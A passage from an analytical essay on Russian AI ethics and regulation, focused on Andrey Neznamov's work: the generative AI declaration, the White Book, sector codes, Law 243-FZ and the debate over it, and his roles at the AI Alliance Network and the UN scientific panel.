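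The declaration is voluntary and contains 14 recommendations for developers and nine for users. Developers should test a service before launch, monitor it afterwards and have experts from different fields check its output against moral norms. They should take reasonable measures to make it safe for minors, say who owns the output, and publish an address where people can report bad results.

The declaration goes further than the Code on two points. It asks developers to disclose generative AI wherever this is possible and not already obvious, rather than only in the sensitive cases that the Code covers. It also asks them to label generated content, visibly or invisibly, where this is "reasonably applicable" and justified by the nature of the service. A developer who chooses hidden marks should also publish a tool for detecting them. Each developer decides when labelling is reasonable, so a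 person looking at an unmarked picture cannot tell whether it is a photograph or AI-generated.

The recommendations for users are more unusual in a document about corporate ethics. The drafters advise users not to rely on generative AI where the task obviously calls for a personal contribution, such as an exam essay, or where it could mislead others. They also advise against deliberately creating "incorrect" information. Their examples are content that breaks the law or generally accepted moral norms, so a true statement could count as "incorrect". They remind users that the law punishes the spread of illegal information even when AI produced it. They do not specify what a developer owes to someone harmed by the output.

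### Neznamov on labelling and liability

In a 2025 article, Neznamov, Elvira Chache and Daria Churilova accept that generative AI carries significant risks. They want rules that protect the legitimate interests of everyone involved and still leave room for the technology to develop. Neznamov and Chache had already compared national approaches in a 2022 paper on a global atlas of AI regulation, written with Dremlyuga and Tretyakova.

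They favour labelling, which they describe as a growing concern of governments. Labels let people identify synthetic content and trace its source. They also reduce developers' legal and reputational risks, which helps explain why large companies would accept them voluntarily.

On liability, the three authors mostly describe state policy. Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, calls for removing "unjustified" restrictions on large generative models and for rules on where developers' responsibility ends. Legislators still had to set that limit. A book Neznamov edited the same year gives a fuller idea of where he and his colleagues might set it.

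### The White Book

The commission presented the White Book at Sber's AI conference in December 2024. The English edition, AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), has 42 questions in eight chapters, on subjects including privacy, generative AI, courts and medicine. The editors chose the first ten questions as the most common concerns, based on surveys that included one by Sberbank.

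Neznamov was editor-in-chief. Two of the other three editors also work for Sberbank and the third, Krainov, works for Yandex, so all four are employees of large AI developers. The book names 32 contributors, including doctors, lawyers, psychologists and a judge. The organisers have variously put the total at more than 80 and more than 90, which may include the many outside experts quoted in the text.

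Each entry opens with a question and a short, boldly worded answer. It then gives recommendations, usually for developers or users, and justifies them with a summary of research and foreign rules. Many entries also describe real cases and end with quotations from experts. In their introduction, the authors call the book a starting point for discussion and say it does not offer universal answers. The format undermines that aim, because anyone who reads only the first paragraph of an entry sees a definite answer.

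#### Digital imitations of people

According to the second entry, it is acceptable to create a digital imitation of a human being, meaning an AI simulation of someone's appearance, voice or behaviour, within the law and under certain conditions. A living person must give explicit consent, knowing the imitation's purpose and audience. Imitations should not discredit the person and should be continuously labelled as artificial. Developers of AI companions should warn users about the risk of becoming attached.

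The authors require the consent of relatives to imitate a dead person. As an exception, relatives or friends may create an imitation for private use in a small circle even if the dead person never agreed to it, but the authors say this needs serious consultation with a psychologist. When the commission discussed the point for its recommendations of April 2024, the option of bringing in psychologists won with 43% of the vote, which was the largest share but not a majority, as the authors call it.

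The evidence they cite is less favourable than their answer. Researchers at Cornell warn that an imitation could express opinions its subject would have rejected. A team at Indiana University found risks even with consent, because seeing a distorted double may change how people see themselves. They also cite a Chinese company that offers to "bring loved ones back to life" from a minute of video for 199 yuan, about $27.50. The head of a rival firm admits he does not know whether such copies help people grieve or prevent it.

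Two psychologists address that question. Olesya Vasilyeva argues that talking to a copy maintains the illusion that the person is alive, so mourning cannot begin. Marina Romanovskaya agrees that it could deepen the trauma of someone in severe grief, but thinks it might help under a therapist's supervision, much as patients already talk to an empty chair. The entry endorses neither view, but its exception for private use covers the situation that worries both women most, in which a bereaved person is alone with the copy. It also offers no rule for relatives who disagree.

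#### Harm to a patient

The eighth entry is about a developer's responsibility when medical AI harms a patient, and here the authors take a clearer position. They leave legal responsibility to medical law. Where the law does not cover a case, they hold a developer ethically responsible for hiding known errors, failing to correct faults or giving too little information about risks. A developer who has clearly explained the risks and limits to medical staff is generally not ethically responsible for the consequences.

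Suppose a company sells software that reads X-rays and warns hospitals that it often misses one kind of tumour. A doctor relies on the software, it misses such a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts too late. By the White Book's standard, the company has done its duty. Under the Russian Civil Code, as the authors explain it, the hospital would compensate the patient if the equipment met all requirements, and the doctor would not be personally liable.

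This is easier on developers than the liability ladder Neznamov sketched with Smith in 2019, under which even a careful developer could have to pay. The two texts are compatible in principle, since one concerns ethics and the other compensation. But issuing a warning takes little effort, so a standard based on warnings gives a company less reason to fix a fault than one that makes it pay.

The quoted experts disagree about who is responsible when medical AI causes harm. Anton Kiselyov, a deputy director at a national medical research centre and one of the book's authors, says the doctor remains entirely responsible for a decision about a patient. Andrey Almazov of the National Medical Knowledge Base association separates two cases. If AI controls the radiation dose of a scanner, the developer is "undoubtedly" responsible for safety. If AI explains test results to a patient in a way that causes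 psychological harm, he thinks the developer is probably responsible too, because the software is now part of a relationship that used to involve only doctor and patient. His second case is hard to reconcile with the authors' answer. The entry's practical examples, such as a Chinese robot that fitted two dental implants, do little to settle the matter because they describe what medical AI can do, not who was held responsible when it failed.

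#### Judges and social ratings

Neznamov gives his own view in the entry on whether AI could replace judges. He wants AI to free courts from routine tasks and reduce errors while strictly following each country's procedural rules. Regulators, in his view, should adapt those rules gradually. Elena Avakian, who heads the commission's group on justice, goes further. She rules out machine judges in criminal trials but says that AI "must" replace judges in simplified civil proceedings. The book's answer falls between these two views. Where the law permits, AI could decide a small class of cases that do not depend on anyone's personality or state of mind.

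UNESCO's Recommendation opposes social rating, and the Code leaves it out. The White Book's entry on the practice calls it extremely debatable, then lists conditions for introducing it: public discussion, transparency, data protection, a right of appeal and regular audits. These would be real safeguards, though much weaker than a prohibition.

### Rules for particular fields

The commission has also issued recommendations on specific topics, including self-driving cars and digital services in 2023 and, later, the transparency of algorithms and digital imitations. The White Book repeats the advice that programmers of self-driving cars should not rank the value of human lives, and that a car should follow the traffic rules unless breaking one is absolutely necessary to avoid a collision.

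Other documents build on the Code, but organisations sign them separately. Global Digital Forum lists declarations on generative AI, responsible exports of technology and general-purpose robots. The 2024 robot principles apply the Code's approach to the machines that Neznamov's 2017 Model Convention was meant to regulate.

Medicine has a full code of its own, which the AI Alliance presented and signatories adopted on 25 April 2025. Ethics officers and signatories had decided two years earlier that the Alliance should take up the subject, and the commission's medical group is responsible for developing ethical standards for healthcare. The group includes employees of medical AI companies and of Sber's medical business, who know the products well but would also have to follow any strict rules they wrote.

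The code for finance came from the Bank of Russia, the central bank, which issued it in July 2025 as a set of recommendations. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Bank of Russia argued that good practice should apply to every type of AI in a financial institution, but that generative AI and AI agents may need more attention, such as training staff on how much human involvement an agent requires and when to intervene. Its code is voluntary, like Neznamov's, but the central bank supervises Sber and other banks, so they have a stronger reason to listen to it than to a commission chaired by one of their own managers.

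## Russia's AI law and Neznamov's international role, 2025 and 2026

Russia had no general law on AI when Neznamov, Chache and Churilova published their 2025 article on the country's "regulatory path". They presented hybrid regulation, which combines statutes, ethical codes and technical standards, as Russia's alternative to a single comprehensive law like the European Union's AI Act. The idea was already government policy, and they note that a strategy session under Prime Minister Mishustin had called for a hybrid approach in September 2023.

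### The case for hybrid regulation

The three authors think governments are cooperating more closely on AI, paying more attention to generative AI and content labels, and using ethics as a regulatory tool. They also describe the world as "cautious about the idea of universal horizontal legislation" and more in favor of flexible rules.

They support the claim about cooperation well, citing two UN resolutions from 2024, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. They support the claim about caution much less well, citing one Russian legal article from 2022 and not comparing countries. The Council of Europe treaty is even evidence against that claim, because it is binding and covers both the public and private sectors.

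They argue mainly that the hybrid approach can balance innovation against the public interest and adapt as technology changes. They do not explain what an EU-style act would get wrong, and most of the article lists existing Russian rules. Developers must register medical AI software as a medical device. A 2023 law requires websites that use recommendation algorithms to disclose this. A 2024 law lets the Ministry of Digital Development order companies to anonymise personal data and upload it to a state system, where approved users can work with it. The Code supplies the ethical part of the approach, and the technical part includes 131 AI standards that officials planned for 2021 to 2024 and a voluntary certification scheme that tests whether algorithms perform as advertised.

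The article is confusing on a central point. It says that countries distrust "horizontal" laws, but then says that Russia has chosen a "horizontal rather than vertical" model. In the usual sense, horizontal rules apply to every sector and vertical rules to one. The Code and the law on recommendation algorithms are horizontal, but the rules on medical software and driverless vehicles are vertical. The phrase may mean that Russia's rules together cover every sector without one overarching act. If so, Russia differs from the EU in how many laws it has and how strict they are, which the word "horizontal" doesn't describe.

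The article cites as progress a fall in the share of respondents who saw regulation as a major obstacle to AI, from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. A centre under the Russian government ran the 2023 survey with a polling organisation, and the article gives no sample size or question wording. The fall is good news for developers, but it cannot show that hybrid regulation works better than a comprehensive act, since Russia had no such act to compare it with. It also doesn't show whether the rules protected anyone other than developers.

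The other figure is the share of the 2020 Concept's provisions carried out by late 2024. Even a share above half does not show whether the important provisions were carried out. The authors are more cautious in their conclusion, warning that Russian law will not become a comprehensive system unless officials keep identifying legal barriers and agree on a direction. An industry association, apparently the AI Alliance under another translation of its name, had drafted a new Concept for the period to 2030.

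### From a broad bill to a narrow law

The article briefly mentions a draft law, "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia", which was released for public discussion in February 2025. Its drafters wanted a comprehensive framework, and a working group discussed the draft at the State Duma. Russia eventually adopted a law based on a different text, which the Ministry of Digital Development published on 18 March 2026.

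According to *AI Law in Russia* (2026), a guide by the law firm BGP Litigation, the ministry's bill gave separate duties to developers, operators, service owners and users. Developers had to remove features that could cause discrimination, and operators had to suspend a system that threatened people's lives or health. Service owners had to label synthetic audio and video. Social networks with more than 100,000 daily users had to look for unlabelled material and either remove it or warn people about it.

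The bill would also have given citizens rights. A loan applicant refused by a bank's chatbot, for example, could have demanded an explanation and a review involving a human. Russian data protection law already offers some protection, because it generally forbids decisions with legal consequences based only on automated processing of personal data, unless the person consents in writing. BGP Litigation considered the bill's safeguards noticeably weaker than this rule.

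Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for harm from defects they could have found with reasonable care. An operator who compensated a victim could then have recovered the money from a developer at fault. These rules, too, were more lenient toward developers than Smith and Neznamov's liability ladder.

Alexander Zhuravlev, a lawyer who took part in the drafting, told Kommersant in May that regulators may have wanted to move the industry from voluntary ethical rules to law. He also argued that amending individual statutes might not produce a coherent system, which directly challenges the hybrid approach's reliance on many separate instruments.

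In *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, the legal scholar Ilya Paschenko (2026) found the bill's categories vague and objected that it left risk criteria and safety requirements to later decrees. A presidential council on civil legislation said parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bankers thought it was too early for detailed restrictions. Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, called overregulation the main risk for AI in Russia and warned that "everything will just come to a standstill", according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026).

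The government rewrote the bill, dropping a ban on cross-border AI systems and the provisions on liability and copyright in AI-generated works. It also removed "trusted models", a category of security-checked systems for use in government and critical infrastructure. The new version reached the Duma on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). Deputies passed it on 8 July, completing all three readings within two days, as CNews' *How Russia Will Regulate Artificial Intelligence to Support Spiritual and Moral Values* (2026) reports. The president signed it later that month as Law 243-FZ.

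### What Law 243-FZ requires

The law covers only large foundation models, general-purpose models that developers can adapt for many tasks. To qualify, a model must have at least one billion parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. Denuo points out that businesses now use models with three billion parameters or more, so the threshold is low. But specialised systems, such as computer vision and website recommendation algorithms, fall outside the law even if they make important decisions.

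Developers can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the conditions that apply to both. The developer must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, or a Russian citizen without another nationality, controls more than half the votes. The model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and it must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

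The Russian developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage of its creation and be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components with open-source licences. A company could therefore build a national model on the Chinese model families Qwen or DeepSeek, as long as it controlled the characteristics the government considers essential.

Status brings state support and access to data. It also lets developers train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical restrictions. The government may also reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), other models already used for those purposes on 1 March 2027 may remain in use until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

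The law places lighter duties on developers than the March bill did. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documents that let others assess safety. Pepeliaev Group notes that these duties do not apply to every developer of a large model. A company that seeks neither status therefore avoids the law's main safety requirements, although it may lose customers in reserved fields.

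Labels are now optional for the person who makes the content. Model owners must make it possible to add a warning to generated audio, images and video, and platforms with more than 500,000 daily Russian users must let people add one when they post. The AI Alliance's voluntary declaration of 2024 goes further by recommending that developers label content themselves where this is reasonable.

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but the rules on labels, copyright and developers' duties start only on 1 March 2027. The law provides that violators will be liable, but it sets no specific penalties.

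### How the law compares with the hybrid approach

A news search under Neznamov's name found no comment from him on Law 243-FZ, though he may have commented elsewhere.

The law is close in form to what he and his co-authors recommended. It is narrow, it leaves most details to decrees, and companies still need ethical codes and technical standards for everything it does not cover. The March bill would have been much closer to a comprehensive act.

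The law's content fits less well. It does not define the limits of developers' responsibility, although the national AI strategy called for rules on this. It also moves part of ethics from voluntary codes into state control. Companies that join the Code agree to take account of moral and spiritual values, whereas under the law the government decides how to verify that a model complies with them. A developer whose model fails the check cannot obtain either status.

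Sber could benefit from this arrangement. The state owns a majority of the company, which should satisfy the test of Russian control, and Vedyakhin was already calling GigaChat a "national" generative model in 2025. There is no evidence that Neznamov shaped these provisions.

### The decrees and the expert draft

Much depends on government decrees that were still unfinished in late 2026. In August the digital ministry prepared a draft that would make it the central regulator of AI. The ministry estimated that this would cost developers, service owners and operators almost 3 billion roubles, according to CNews' *Russians to Be Saved from the Dangerous AI of Ozon and Wildberries* (2026). Business lobbyists tried to get online marketplaces exempted, but the ministry refused.

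In October the ministry announced that it was preparing six decrees. Life.ru's *Digital Ministry Defines Requirements for AI Models* (2026) reports that by 27 November the ministry had drawn up a package with the IT industry and opened the drafts to public discussion. The drafts include the requirements for sovereign and national models and the procedure for granting each status, according to Sostav's *Digital Ministry Develops Rules for Regulating and Developing AI in Russia* (2026). An expert told the radio station Business FM (2026) that the paperwork could slow the development of Russian models.

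A separate expert draft, "On the Safe Use of AI Systems", appeared in October. Bogdan Bobrov (2026) describes its main proposals in *A Law for the Neural Network*, published in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The draft would create a register of trusted AI systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases, require humans to review significant decisions, and divide responsibility for errors among those involved. Much of this resembles what the government removed from the March bill, but in October the text was only a proposal.

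### Should the rules be stricter?

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the cybersecurity company InfoWatch, told Business FM that the law had abandoned its original purpose of containing the risks of AI and that the final text only prescribes its use. She also criticised the speed of its passage, saying it took a week from introduction to adoption. By the official dates, it took nearly two weeks, which is still very little time to examine the country's first AI law.

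Elena Butaeva, a legal scholar at the Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University, notes in *The AI Law Recognises That Artificial Intelligence Can Be Better than a Human* (2026) that the revised bill lost eight substantial articles and no longer mentions users. She thinks developers, owners and users should all have defined rights and duties. She also finds it unclear whether the law is meant to serve the economy, defence or technological progress in general.

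Talia Khabrieva, who directs the government's institute of legislation, proposed that officials be allowed to use AI as an assistant but not to let it make decisions, according to Vladislav Kulikov's *Legal Scholars Propose Three Rules for the Use of AI by the Authorities* (2026). The White Book is more permissive about AI in courts.

Opponents of stricter rules mostly argue that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. Valentin Malykh of MWS AI, part of MTS, told Bobrov that leading models now appear every week, while an average bill took about half a year to pass the last Duma. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but it does not justify leaving out liability or a right to human review, because neither depends on which model a company uses.

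Denis Astafyev, who founded a financial technology platform, thinks the rules for an AI system should depend on how dangerous it is. He wants monitoring, records of failures and repeat checks for medical AI, but sees no point in imposing them on a greeting-card generator. Law 243-FZ instead bases duties on a model's size and the status its developer chooses. It does not cover a small diagnostic system, although rules on medical devices may still apply.

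Cost is a more serious objection. Bobrov warns that large companies can afford tests and lawyers but small developers may not be able to, so strict rules could strengthen the biggest firms. Sber would be one of the firms to benefit. But the same concern applies to the present law, because meeting the conditions for sovereign status also takes money and computing power.

Vesti's *Expert Explains the Need to Regulate AI in Russia* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defends the law as offering opportunities without bans. In the same report, Anton Konushin, a researcher at the AI institute AIRI, says that companies need to know which models they may use with sensitive data. The two categories could help with that once the decrees are final. Konushin's argument supports certifying models for sensitive work, but it doesn't justify leaving victims of AI errors without specific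 rules.

### The Code abroad

Neznamov has also promoted the Code outside Russia, where it already had members by 2023. At the Global Digital Forum in 2025, another 33 organisations joined, from 22 countries:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Africa | Burundi, Congo, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda |
| Asia | Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Philippines, Saudi Arabia |
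| Europe | Portugal, Serbia, United Kingdom |
| Latin America | Cuba |

These signings brought the number of foreign members to more than 80, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). The forum's figure of more than 50 international companies would be consistent with this if it excluded the new members.

Neznamov overstated the signings when he called them a "massive accession of new countries" that confirmed global demand for ethical standards. The new members were organisations, not states, and averaged one or two per country. The Alliance's announcement does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any develops important AI systems. Parts of the Code, such as the commitment to help build a Russian "national school" of AI, also make little sense for a foreign signatory.

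The announcement lists Neznamov as secretary general of the AI Alliance Network, an international body founded in 2024 for the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others). By November 2025 it included 17 industry associations from 14 countries, Vedyakhin told Khaleej Times in *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025). Some members were from outside BRICS, including Serbia, Chile and Azerbaijan, and the network was negotiating with Arab states. Russia's AI Alliance chaired the secretariat that year.

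The network's largest research project, Global AI Horizons, collects scientists' views on which areas of AI are most promising. More than 200 people from 25 countries had taken part by then, and the network had held nine workshops on subjects such as AI safety and the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The network also runs joint training and takes part in discussions at the UN.

Vedyakhin openly described exports of Russian AI to BRICS markets as an opportunity with high potential and said that similar rules in those countries would make trade in technology easier. The Russian state shares this aim, and its revised AI strategy calls for promoting both domestic technologies and Russian ethical standards abroad. Neznamov's work for the network may spread useful safety practices, but it also serves his employer's business and his government's policy.

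### The UN Panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Neznamov to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts. The vote was 117 to 2, with two abstentions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

Ukraine objected to Neznamov's membership, arguing that his ties to a state-owned bank created a conflict of interest. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so he formally represents neither Russia nor Sber. This rule addresses the worry that he might act on instructions, but he still has an interest in the success of his employer, which develops and sells AI.

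Other panel members also work for AI companies or public employers, so neither kind of job sets Neznamov apart. The United Nations lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce on the panel, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Ukraine's objection is stronger when his roles are considered together, because he works for a state-controlled AI developer and promotes abroad a code that his government wants to export. But he is one of 40 members, which limits his ability to steer the panel's findings.

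His UN biography mentions his job at Sberbank, so the connection is public. It also says he chairs the "Russian National AI Ethics Commission". This is the AI Alliance's commission, but a reader could easily mistake it for a state regulator.
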